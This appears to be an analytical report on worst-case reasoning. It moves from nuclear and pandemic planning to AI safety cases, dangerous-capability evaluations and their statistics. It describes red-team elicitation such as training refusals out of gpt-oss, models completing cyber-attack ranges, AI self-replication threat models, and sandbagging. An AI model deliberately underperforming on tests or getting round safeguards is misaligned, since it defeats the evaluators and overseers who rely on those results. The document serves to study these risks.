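The condition about the equipment failed because large and small leaks call for different responses. A large break requires such a fast response that the equipment must act automatically. A smaller accident may develop slowly, so its outcome can depend on what people do. At Three Mile Island the equipment failures were much less dramatic than those the engineers had analysed, but their effects confused the people in charge. Large breaks were the worst case for how fast the equipment had to respond,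 but small ones made it harder for operators to understand what was happening in the plant. The commission added that combinations of small failures were also worth studying because they were likely to happen much more often than huge accidents.

A safety analysis that leaves out the operators gives an upper limit on how bad an accident can be only if operators can't make it worse. Roger Mattson, who directed the Division of Systems Safety at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the commission that people had thought of the operator as "a force for good". On that view, leaving the operator out made an analysis more conservative, because every accident would look worse than it would be with the operator's help. But at Three Mile Island, operators turned down the system that would have kept the core cool.

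In *Supplemental Views*, Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, disputed part of this history. He agreed that small breaks needed more emphasis, but pointed out that engineers had analysed and predicted this type of accident before it happened. He also rejected the suggestion that the focus on large breaks explained why the operators were unprepared for the hydrogen that formed in the reactor. An analysis of a break of any size would have predicted a lot of hydrogen if it had assumed as little cooling water as the operators allowed.

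Pigford blamed poor training, unworkable procedures and the failure to act on earlier experience at other reactors. In his account, the safety analyses had not allowed for these weaknesses or their possible consequences if the relief valve stuck open. Regulators had also paid too little attention to the operators' ability to defeat the safety system.

His correction matters because it shows that somebody had already analysed the small break, so the lesson can't simply be that somebody should have. But the plant's operators had no training or procedures that would have let them use the analysis, and the assumption that they would leave the cooling on remained. The commission's finding that large breaks dominated people's attention is consistent with this, because the small-break analysis may have had little influence.

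The regulators' test was already severe in other ways. Despite its name, the NRC's "single-failure" criterion required a company to assume at least three failures, according to Pigford. These were any credible component failure, the loss of either all external or all internal power, and the failure of whichever other active component would make things worst. The company had to show that radiation outside the plant would still stay within the limits. This is close to an envelope, but all the failures Pigford describes are equipment failures, and adding more of them would not have included an operator who turns down the cooling water.

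The approach did much better at limiting radiation outside the plant. Pigford noted that the containment building held all but a small fraction of the radioactive material, and that the release would have a negligible effect on physical health. Staff analyses indicated that the containment would have survived even a meltdown. The owners still lost a reactor, and the public was frightened for a few days, partly because NRC officials wrongly concluded that a hydrogen bubble might explode. Planning for large accidents had helped limit the radiation dose, but not these other two harms.

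Pigford complained that the NRC relied too heavily on conservative models and assumptions. He wanted realistic analyses as well, to show how large the safety margins were. A plant can pass a very demanding calculation without anyone learning how it would behave when something more ordinary goes wrong.

### An influenza plan for every pandemic

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the UK's risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first from the public inquiry she chairs, that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

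British officials grouped related risks around a "reasonable worst-case scenario". They intended it to be challenging but plausible, and it had to meet a threshold of likelihood and be representative of the consequences. It left out unlikely events, so it was not a bound, and unlike the EPA's "reasonable worst case", it was not a range of percentiles. After the swine flu pandemic of 2009–2010, an official review by Dame Deirdre Hine recorded unease that people might mistake such a scenario for a prediction.

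The officials' 2019 assessment had two scenarios for infectious disease. In the first, an influenza pandemic made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the second, an outbreak of some other emerging disease caused 2,000 non-fatal cases and 200 deaths. Influenza was the only pandemic-scale scenario, and the officials assumed that it was representative enough of all pandemics. They reasoned that if the country could handle influenza, it should be able to handle anything else that spread as widely.

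This ordering rested mainly on history and expert opinion. Officials estimated a 3% chance of a pandemic in any year because there had been three in the 20th century. Experts throughout the Western world regarded influenza as the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. The smaller scenario was based solely on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. The expert committee that advised on it called an event of that size likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The Department of Health still used no other basis for the scenario. In effect, officials treated the size of one past outbreak as a limit on future ones.

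The influenza scenario was severe enough if judged by deaths alone. It assumed more deaths than the UK later recorded from Covid-19, although the comparison is rough because the scenario left out any measures to slow the disease, while the real total came after several lockdowns.

The scenario was a poor guide to what the country needed to do. Officials had left countermeasures out of it because their effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict. As a result, Hallett found, planners treated widespread illness and death as inevitable and prepared to deal with them instead of stopping the spread. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this a failure of "doctrine". Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed. He accepted that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but thought it sensible to have a plan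 for when everything else failed.

Officials assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak in the smaller scenario under control, but they had no scenario in which a pandemic required contact tracing. The UK entered 2020 without a system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could expand to the necessary size. It virtually abandoned its 2011 pandemic strategy the first time it used it.

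Leaving out the response had seemed cautious, just as leaving out the operators had seemed cautious to nuclear engineers. A scenario without a response may well give an upper limit on deaths from the disease, but not on total harm, because the response can also cause harm. A government board noted in 2022 that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. The pre-pandemic assessments had not examined that risk, so ministers had no analysis of it when they had to choose.

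For the smaller scenario, the risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly stated that the Department of Health had a national contingency plan for SARS, which would be the basis for dealing with any future outbreak. The inquiry asked for the plan but never received one covering the whole UK, and Hallett was not satisfied that the plan had ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach, telling the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The system identified the capabilities the country would need and relied on adapting them quickly. Her staff also lacked the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios. Other witnesses described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen.

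Hallett accepted that it had been rational to include both scenarios, but not to exclude other possibilities. SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Hallett made this judgement after the event, and nobody can show how much difference a third scenario would have made. Hammond's argument about cost is also serious. But her defence relied on adapting existing capabilities, and the country had no large contact-tracing system to adapt.

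The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended moving away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios towards a wider, representative range of scenarios. The government had already added more generic pandemic scenarios to its 2022 assessment.

### What made some orderings more reliable

The chemical and disinfectant rules are based on mechanisms. Disinfectants destroy enveloped viruses easily because the envelope is fragile, and chemical A does more damage than its relatives because more of it gets into the body. These explanations also apply to untested members of the family. British officials had no similar reason to think that an influenza pandemic would be more demanding than others in every way that mattered. They knew that influenza had caused pandemics before and that experts feared it most. This justified preparing for it but did not show that the preparations would work for a coronavirus.

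Nuclear engineers did have a mechanism, since water escapes faster through a larger hole. But a mechanism is not enough unless it covers everything that affects the outcome, and theirs covered only the equipment.

The family also needs defined boundaries, so that people can tell whether a new case belongs to it. The EPA assigns a virus to a tier based on its structure, once scientists have identified it. ECHA expects a company to define the boundaries of its group of chemicals and keep its predictions inside them. In one of ECHA's examples, a company may use tests on compounds with chains of 12 and 18 carbon atoms to predict the effects of those with 14 and 16, but it may not use tests on much shorter chains without further explanation. There was no comparable boundary around the next pandemic or the mistakes a confused operator might make.

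Even a closed family with a known mechanism may have no single worst member, because its members can differ in several ways that matter. Disinfectant makers avoid this problem because they need to rank viruses only by how well they survive, and chemical companies avoid it by arguing about one property at a time. But pandemics differ in how they spread, how many people they kill and which countermeasures work, and reactor accidents differ in speed and in how much they demand of the operators. Planners for pandemics and reactor accidents need a separate worst case for each dimension, which may be feasible even for an agency that cannot write a scenario for every disease or leak. They would still have to consider combinations, such as Covid-19, which called for contact tracing, as in Britain's SARS scenario, on the scale of its influenza scenario.

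## The argument from a failed proxy, premise by premise

An AI developer that releases a model because it failed the dangerous-capability tests is making what safety researchers call an inability argument. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on this argument to show that their systems were safe. Joshua Clymer and three co-authors had set it out that March in *Safety Cases*, which compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it.

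The conclusion covers any realistic setting. The AI could not cause the harm even if the developer removed every restriction and published the model for anyone to copy. *Safety Cases* reaches this conclusion from six premises, in which the "red team" is a group of people who play the attacker:

1. The red team has identified strategies that users, or the AI itself, could use to cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that an AI that fails them cannot carry out those strategies.
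3. The AI fails the proxy tasks even after further training on how to do them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the AI has.
5. The AI will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and the AI at finding strategies.

Premises 3 to 5 are about the model, and developers support them with elicitation and an allowance for later improvement. The other premises are about the hazard family and the proxy, and require that the list of strategies has no serious gaps, that a model that fails the proxy cannot carry out any strategy on the list, and that attackers will not think of a much better strategy. Even perfect measurement of the model would not make these premises less doubtful.

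### What a failed proxy has to block

Each strategy is a route to the harm, made up of steps that must all succeed, so a necessary-step proxy can block it.

*Safety Cases* gives the example of an AI system that acquires destructive power on its own. Its strategy is to survive, copy itself across the internet, and make a profit until it has a great deal of money. The proxy task is to use a web browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

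This is only an example, but it shows how hard the premises are to satisfy. A system that could not open the account might still earn money on another site, or persuade a person to open the account for it. It might also acquire power without money, in which case the list of strategies would be incomplete. Failing a test of whether the system can get a copy of itself running on another computer would rule out more strategies, because a system that cannot do this cannot spread by its own efforts, however it earns its money. But a person could still make the copy for it.

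### The cyber template, level by level

Goemans and colleagues worked out the argument for the case of cyber attacks in a template with eight levels, numbered 0 to 7. The levels start with a broad claim that can't be tested directly and end with a score that anyone can check. At some levels the developer divides a claim into parts and has to show that the list is complete. At others the developer replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test, and has to show that the test is a fair substitute.

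Level 0 is the claim that the whole system poses no unacceptable risk. The template expresses this in words rather than as a probability of harm because Goemans and colleagues think nobody can yet estimate that probability reliably from test results. Level 1 divides the risk into areas such as cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. The developer must claim that no major area is missing and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

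Level 2 divides cyber attacks into conventional ones and novel ones, where novel means any attack that is not conventional. This covers every attack, but it puts everything unforeseen into the novel category, for which the template has no proxy tasks. The developer instead has to watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and be ready to withdraw the model quickly. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm may happen faster than the developer can respond, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model, people will already have copies.

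At Level 3 the developer lists risk models for the conventional attacks. Each model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the capability threshold is raising a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure, and the developer claims that the AI cannot do this. The list of methods may have gaps because governments keep some methods secret, so the template suggests that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities.

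Level 4 contains the proxy tasks, which are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. A challenge in the first set might be to identify which file contains a flaw, and then which lines of code. Each set has score thresholds that correspond to different kinds of attacker.

At Level 5 the developer defends the tasks and the thresholds. To set a threshold, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices 40%. If non-experts with the model solve 20%, the model has helped them but has not brought them to the apprentices' level, so the developer's claim still holds. The figures could still be misleading, since volunteers in a study may try less hard than criminals would, and a developer eager to release its model has a reason to choose tasks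 the model does badly on. Scores on separate tasks may also fail to reflect what a model can do when it combines the skills.

Level 6 covers the ways of running the test. A person can work with the model through a chat window, or evaluators can build an agent on top of the model and let it attempt the challenges, with or without supervision. The template calls for testing both because an attacker with some technical skill could do better by building an agent than by chatting. Level 7 contains the scores and a claim that the evaluators got the model's best performance.

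Setting thresholds proved difficult in practice. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, describes months of work on dangerous-capability tests with a team at Anthropic. The team considered treating hacking as a concern only if a model reached certain levels of ability in hacking, planning and social engineering. Duvenaud says that combining these "just became really a big mess", and the team felt unable to defend the resulting arguments. They also kept asking whether they were measuring the hard part of an attack. One person he mentions thought the hard part was waiting for the right moment, while another emphasised predicting what would look suspicious.

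Goemans and colleagues assume some of the template's completeness claims without giving evidence. They ask whether anyone can know they have identified all the relevant risk models, and call dealing with this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of advanced AI.

### Routes that avoid the proxy

Barnett and Thiergart object that a proxy does not support a strong safety argument if there is an unanticipated way to complete the dangerous task without the skill the proxy tests. They think evaluators might be able to learn the available routes as well as human attackers know them, although this would be hard if the attacker were a well-resourced state. But they do not see how to justify the same assumption for an AI system acting on its own, because it might notice routes that people miss or follow a known route in an "inhuman" way that does not require the tested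 skill.

AI models do have unusual mixtures of strengths. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. This is also a problem for the cyber template, which recommends testing at least the easiest risk models. Evaluators who rank risk models by how hard they are for people may leave out the one that is easiest for an AI.

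AISI's test on the Zero Energy range shows that experts can miss routes. AISI did not plant a route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another website's summary, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route. The two Astra models found one with help from the router fault, which AISI's review had also missed.

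The designers in this case knew the whole network, which was much smaller than a real company's, and still overlooked something important. But attackers often find flaws that a network's designers missed, and the list of risk models would fail only if evaluators overlooked a whole category of attack. This case doesn't show that they would. It is stronger evidence against an argument that depends on knowing every path through a particular system.

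The inability argument does not require a perfect red team. *Safety Cases* accepts that red teams will miss some routes and asks developers to show that attackers are unlikely to do much better than the red team did. The developer has to work out who the attackers might be and what resources and motivation they have, and to leave a margin for improvements in the software people build around models. The developer could also test the AI's ability to plan, because a system that plans badly is unlikely to devise a strategy that experts missed.

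That last reply has become harder to use. The models in the Zero Energy test received only an objective. In AISI's words, quoted by Help Net Security, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. A developer could hardly defend these models as bad at planning. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues could still describe it as speculative whether AI would lead to novel attacks. A controlled test does not settle that question, but the result makes it riskier for a developer to rely on a list of conventional attacks.

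Outside critics can also look for missing routes. *Safety Cases* recommends that regulators read the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. The idea came from an investigation into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The investigation's author wanted evaluators to concentrate on finding potential failures. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly searched for cases of severe harm that had not required a capability Google DeepMind's argument treated as necessary.

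Evaluators can also give the model a goal and let it choose the route. After giving up on separate thresholds, Duvenaud and his colleagues built tests with large code bases and other rich settings so that they would not have to decide in advance how a model would attack. Zero Energy is open-ended in the same way. Such a test can reveal routes that nobody listed, as long as the test environment contains them. For instance, a test set in a simulated company with no employees cannot reveal an attack that works by deceiving employees.

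### Steps that someone else supplies

A route may stay open even if the model fails a necessary step on it, because a person with the missing skill, an existing program or another AI model may do that step. Every success still includes the step, but the model doesn't have to complete it.

A single obstacle can hide the rest of what a model can do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did not complete the range, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking operational technology. An attacker who could handle those sections would have brought the model to the operational technology it never reached.

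The router fault in Zero Energy had the opposite effect, because it let the models skip a step that AISI had meant to include. According to Help Net Security, they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the external machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If a model succeeds only from inside, AISI will know that getting in was the obstacle, and that anyone who could get the model inside would remove it.

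AI models can also supply steps for each other. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that built on another model's progress, which saved time and money. Evaluators who test each model alone, on a fresh system, would miss this.

The threat model has to specify what help the attacker has. The template by Goemans and colleagues partly does this, because its claim is about a non-expert with access to the model rather than the model alone. If the evaluators test real non-experts, the score includes whatever those people can contribute. It does not include help from a specialist an attacker might hire, or from a second model with different strengths, unless the evaluators allow these in the test.

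### Covering every route with a set of proxies

Evaluators can partly answer both objections by choosing more carefully which steps to test. If every route passes through one difficult step, a single proxy for that step covers the whole family. If there is no such step, they can choose a set of proxies so that every route contains at least one step the model fails.

Let *r* be a route and *s* any step on it. For a model working alone, the limit from a necessary-step proxy applies to every step, so

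*p*(*M*,*r*) ≤ the lowest *p*(*M*,*s*) of any step on *r*.

An attacker can choose the most promising route, so the limit for a single attempt is the highest limit for any one route.

The diagram below shows an invented family with three routes. The number after each step is the model's success rate on a proxy that is no harder than the step.

| Route | Steps | Limit for the route |
|---|---|---|
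| 1 | K (90%) → Q (2%) → R (80%) | 2% |
| 2 | L (70%) → Q (2%) → S (60%) | 2% |
| 3 | T (85%) → V (4%) → R (80%) | 4% |

Suppose the evaluators start with a proxy for Q. The model's failure covers routes 1 and 2, but not route 3, which does not include Q. They then test V, and the model's failure there covers route 3. The limit for one attempt is now 4%. An attacker who tried each route once would have at most an 8% chance of succeeding, the sum of the three limits.

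Routes 1 and 3 also share R, but a proxy for R is of little use because the model succeeds at it 80% of the time. Evaluators need steps that are common to several routes and difficult for the model.

Using few proxies has a drawback, because the limits for routes 1 and 2 both depend on Q. If a new version of the model mastered Q, they would rise to 80% and 60%. An accomplice who could do Q would raise them just as much, even though the model had not improved. To rule out the harm despite this accomplice, the evaluators would need another step on each route that neither the accomplice nor the model can do.

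Two models used together can defeat the argument in the same way. Suppose a second model always completes Q and fails every other step. Evaluators testing it alone would find that it could not complete any route, and they have already reached a reassuring conclusion about the first model. Together, the two models might complete route 1 up to 80% of the time.

A fourth route that avoided both Q and V would also invalidate the 4% limit. The best protection is to test a step that the harm itself requires, whatever method the attacker uses. For example, anyone who steals a file from a company has to get the file out, whichever way they got in. Testing such a step also covers routes that nobody has thought of. But steps this general are often easy, so the evaluators would probably have to keep their narrower proxies and say that the 4% limit applies to an attacker who takes one of the three known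 routes without help.

This works best for the attackers with the fewest options. Evaluators may be able to predict with some confidence which routes a lone novice would try and what help the novice could get. They cannot do this for a state, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can do it for an autonomous AI. They conclude that regulators should require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and should stop development if the justification is inadequate. Evaluators can still run the tests without the justification, but on this view the developer should not use the results to argue that a system is safe.

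### What happened to the cyber argument in 2026

Models gradually began to pass the kind of test that the 2024 template relied on. The template's main example requires a model that cannot turn a non-expert into an apprentice. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that the best models could frequently complete apprentice-level tasks themselves, and warned that small computing budgets hide what recent models can do. No model could complete expert-level capture-the-flag challenges before April 2025, but a year later AISI reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview.

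A developer could still argue that a real attack requires more than isolated skills. Taking over a company's network can involve dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that solves separate challenges might be unable to link those steps together. For the inability argument, the necessary step became sustaining a long attack.

AISI built The Last Ones to measure this ability. It is a 32-step simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Before Mythos Preview, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version had also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

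With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. This matters little for the inability argument, because 3 successes were enough to show that the model could do the task. The Cooling Tower result matters more, because an argument that relied on the model's failure there would have lasted about a month. AISI noted that its estimates can change with later versions of a single model as well as with new releases.

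The earlier failures were useful evidence because a model that cannot take over an undefended network, even when it starts with access, should not be able to take over the same network after the owner adds defenses. This reasoning no longer applied once Mythos Preview succeeded. AISI could say that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems after gaining access, but it did not know whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

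A simulation can also leave out things that would help an attacker. Some of Zero Energy's omissions made the models' task easier, including a Windows protection that AISI had switched off for technical reasons. But the simulation also lacked real users and "legacy clutter" (the old systems that companies accumulate), according to Help Net Security. In a real company, either might provide a way in. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

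If a cyber range has no defenders, a model's success there is weaker evidence that it could attack a real network. If the range also lacks users and old systems, failure is weaker evidence of safety, because a model that found no way through the simulation might have found one in an ordinary office. Failure therefore bounds the model's danger only if the range includes every common kind of weakness.

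If a model passes one proxy, its developer can move to a harder one and make a narrower claim. After The Last Ones, the developer could have claimed that its model was unable to break into hardened networks, which is roughly what Zero Energy tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have given some support to that claim about Sol, but the developer could not make the same claim about either Astra model.

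### From inability to safeguards

*Safety Cases* had rated inability arguments strong for current systems but weak for more powerful ones, because an AI that could do half of the economy's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. It predicted that inability arguments would stop working and that developers would then turn to control arguments, which claim that restrictions on the AI prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

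AI developers have moved in this direction on cyber capabilities. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a group of partners who would use it for defence (Airbus Protect, 2026). OpenAI released its Astra models more widely, but with safeguards against cyber attacks. AISI's description of the remaining barriers, quoted by Mathur, begins with safeguards and monitoring. An attacker would also have to get into a network and avoid or outpace its security team. None of these barriers depends on the model being unable to carry out the attack.

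The earlier objections still apply to a developer that relies on safeguards. The red team can miss a way around the safeguards, just as it could miss a route to the original harm. The supplied-step objection also applies, because if one model blocks a user's request, the user may be able to get that step from another model with weaker safeguards.

Unlike the inability argument, a control argument also needs the premise that the developer keeps the model itself secure, since anyone with a copy can remove the restrictions. Control arguments of this kind therefore don't work for models that developers publish for download. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects downloadable models to have capabilities like those of the Astra models during 2027.

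## What a model's failures on a test can prove

An inability argument requires the model to fail its proxy tasks, and evaluators can check this by running the tasks. But they run each task a limited number of times with the prompts and tools they have, then draw a conclusion about attackers who may try more often and with better tools.

### From no successes to an upper limit

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of completing a proxy task on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Evaluators who see *n* failures can rule out any value of *p* that would have made this very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the 95% upper limit on *p* is

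1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs, all of them failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The limit falls slowly because a model that succeeds 5% of the time will often fail 20 times in a row. For more than about 20 runs, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

Statisticians have used this calculation for decades. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety benchmarks such as AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses, evaluators can rule out a harm rate of 1%, since 299 clean responses are enough for that. But a clean result is much weaker evidence about rarer harms. It is 77% as likely from a model with a harm rate of 0.1% as from one with a rate of 0.05%, so it barely helps evaluators distinguish the two. Kaur concludes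 that for the rarest harms, no benchmark of a feasible size could provide strong evidence of safety.

The limit also depends on how evaluators spread their runs. If the model fails all 60 runs, the 4.9% limit applies to a single task only if every run used that task. If each run used a different task, the 4.9% limit applies to the average, and the limit for any single task is 95%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that an average pass rate doesn't show how success rates vary between tasks. An average of 3% could mean that the model succeeds at every task 3% of the time, or that it always succeeds at 3% of the tasks and always fails the rest. An attacker would prefer the second kind of model and use it for the tasks it always completes.

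Statistical limits can even cover kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets an upper limit on the chance that the next session with a system will show a new kind of failure. It tests the method in 1,000 simulated evaluations, each drawing 3,000 sessions at random from a collection of 4,961. The limit concerns further sessions from the same collection. An attack by someone looking for a weakness is not a random draw from past sessions, so such a limit would not apply to it.

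### Repeated attempts and several routes

A low upper bound on the success rate per attempt can still allow a high chance of success over many attempts. If a model succeeds 4.9% of the time and an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.951⁵⁰, or about 92%. To keep the chance over 50 attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be at most about 0.1%. Evaluators would need to see roughly 2,900 failures in a row to establish that.

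Real attempts may not be independent. If a model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it may fail all 50 times for that reason, and the later attempts then add little risk. Evaluators usually can't tell from a record of failures whether the attempts were independent, so the cautious assumption is that each new attempt gives the attacker another chance.

As in the three-route example, the limits for separate routes add up. If a policy allows a 4.9% chance of success on each of the family's eight routes, an attacker who tries all eight could have a chance of success as high as 8 × 4.9%, or about 39%.

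Evaluators can set a lower limit on the sum of the eight success rates if all eight limits come from tests with no successes. With sixty failed runs on each route, or 480 in total, the 95% upper limit on the sum is only about 5%, provided the evaluators planned in advance to analyse the runs together. This calculation doesn't apply if any run succeeds, or if the eight limits come from expert estimates or policy thresholds.

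### Estimating rare successes from milestones

Running a long task thousands of times is expensive, so evaluators have looked for shortcuts. In 2024 Phuong and co-authors divided long tasks into milestones that the model had to pass in order. For each milestone, they set up the computer as if the model had already passed the earlier ones, ran the model several times from there, and combined the results. A model with a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones would complete the whole task about once in 10,000 runs, but evaluators can expect to see it pass each milestone about once in ten runs.

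One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and co-authors reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete try at the task would succeed.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what the same 40 failures imply about someone who keeps trying. The result depends on how much progress each failure erases. Their target was 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%, and they counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The 40 failures are enough to meet this target for up to 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted proof) if every failure sends the model back to the start, but for only 10 attempts if the model keeps every milestone it has passed.

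Ten failures at each of four milestones cannot rule out a success rate of 8.8% at each one. A model with that success rate would need about 18,000 attempts on average to pass all four if it had to start again after each failure. It would need only about 45 if it kept its progress, as an attacker might by keeping access already gained to a network.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also state three assumptions that the calculation depends on and the tests don't check. They assume that the model has no route that skips a milestone, that it does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, and that it doesn't improve with practice.

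Højmark and colleagues (2024) found that milestone estimates can be too low, because a model may pass the milestones in a different order, skip one, or solve the problem in a way the evaluators did not expect. When graders looked only at the final answer in one set of ten small computer tasks, the measured success rate was above the milestone method's upper limit on seven of them. On one task the upper limit was 48%, but the model succeeded 79% of the time. The objection about missing routes therefore applies here too, since milestones describe only the route the evaluators had in mind.

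Phuong and co-authors used another method for milestones that the model never passed. At each step, the model generated several actions. An expert went through them, from most to least probable according to the model, and chose the first that seemed likely to make progress. Phuong and co-authors then estimated how likely the model was to succeed without the expert. If the expert chose the action in position *i*, they gave that step a probability of 1 / (*i* × (*i* + 1)).

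This formula gives a probability of only 1/2 even when the model's first choice is right. A model that always gets ten easy steps right would therefore receive an estimate of 1 in 1,024 for a task it never fails. Such a score may show roughly how much help a model needs, but it can't be an upper limit on how often the model succeeds alone.

### When weak elicitation makes the limit too low

All of these calculations apply only to the model as the evaluators ran it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, on which GPT-4 Turbo originally succeeded 5% of the time. Another team then built better supporting software around the same model, which raised its success rate to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. Repeating the original test would have made the 5% figure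 more precise, but it would not have shown how well the model could do with better software.

Kaur uses invented numbers to show why a better method can provide more evidence than extra runs. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 10% of the time against safe ones. A single failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. A fixed set of prompts that draws harmful responses 0.1% of the time from dangerous models and 0.05% of the time from safe ones would need about 4,400 clean responses to provide as much evidence. Evaluators rarely know these rates, because measuring them requires models already known to be dangerous or safe.

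A model that recognises a test might also deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart note that further training on the task might bring out the hidden ability if evaluators have examples of success to train on. Evaluators have no such examples for attacks that humans haven't discovered.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current evaluation methods cannot establish upper limits on what a model can do, because no principled test shows whether elicitation has reached the model's best performance. They make a partial exception for misuse by people, where evaluators only have to be better than attackers at bringing out the model's abilities. Evaluators are more likely to outdo an amateur than a state. The exception does not cover an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that its evaluators failed to bring out.

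### OpenAI's worst-case study of an open-weight model

Anyone can download OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and train them further, so a test of the released version would miss what an attacker could turn it into. Before publishing the models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to outdo attackers by training the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

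Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. It almost completely stopped refusing and kept its general abilities. They then gave it a web browser and trained it on biology problems, and separately trained it to solve capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level in both areas.

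In biology, the trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3, and the extra training had little effect. Neither model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Other ways of improving its cyber performance added at most four percentage points.

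According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either area, even after this training. The company then released both models.

Elicitation has to suit the subject. In the study, the released model scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, and much of the later improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither change helped much with the cyber tests, which the model had never refused. It usually failed those for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early.

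By extending a curve from their results, Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges if it had 367 tries at each. They thought that so many tries might be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system, a difference that a score for one try would not have captured.

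The paper's "worst case" is the worst that this team could produce for one kind of attacker in 2025. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the model's best performance because their training data was limited and their supporting software was simple. They also did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of their tests were harmless proxies for difficult steps, and the scores on some were uncertain by several percentage points. They compared the model with other companies' open-weight models without giving those models the same training, so they probably understated what attackers could already do with them.

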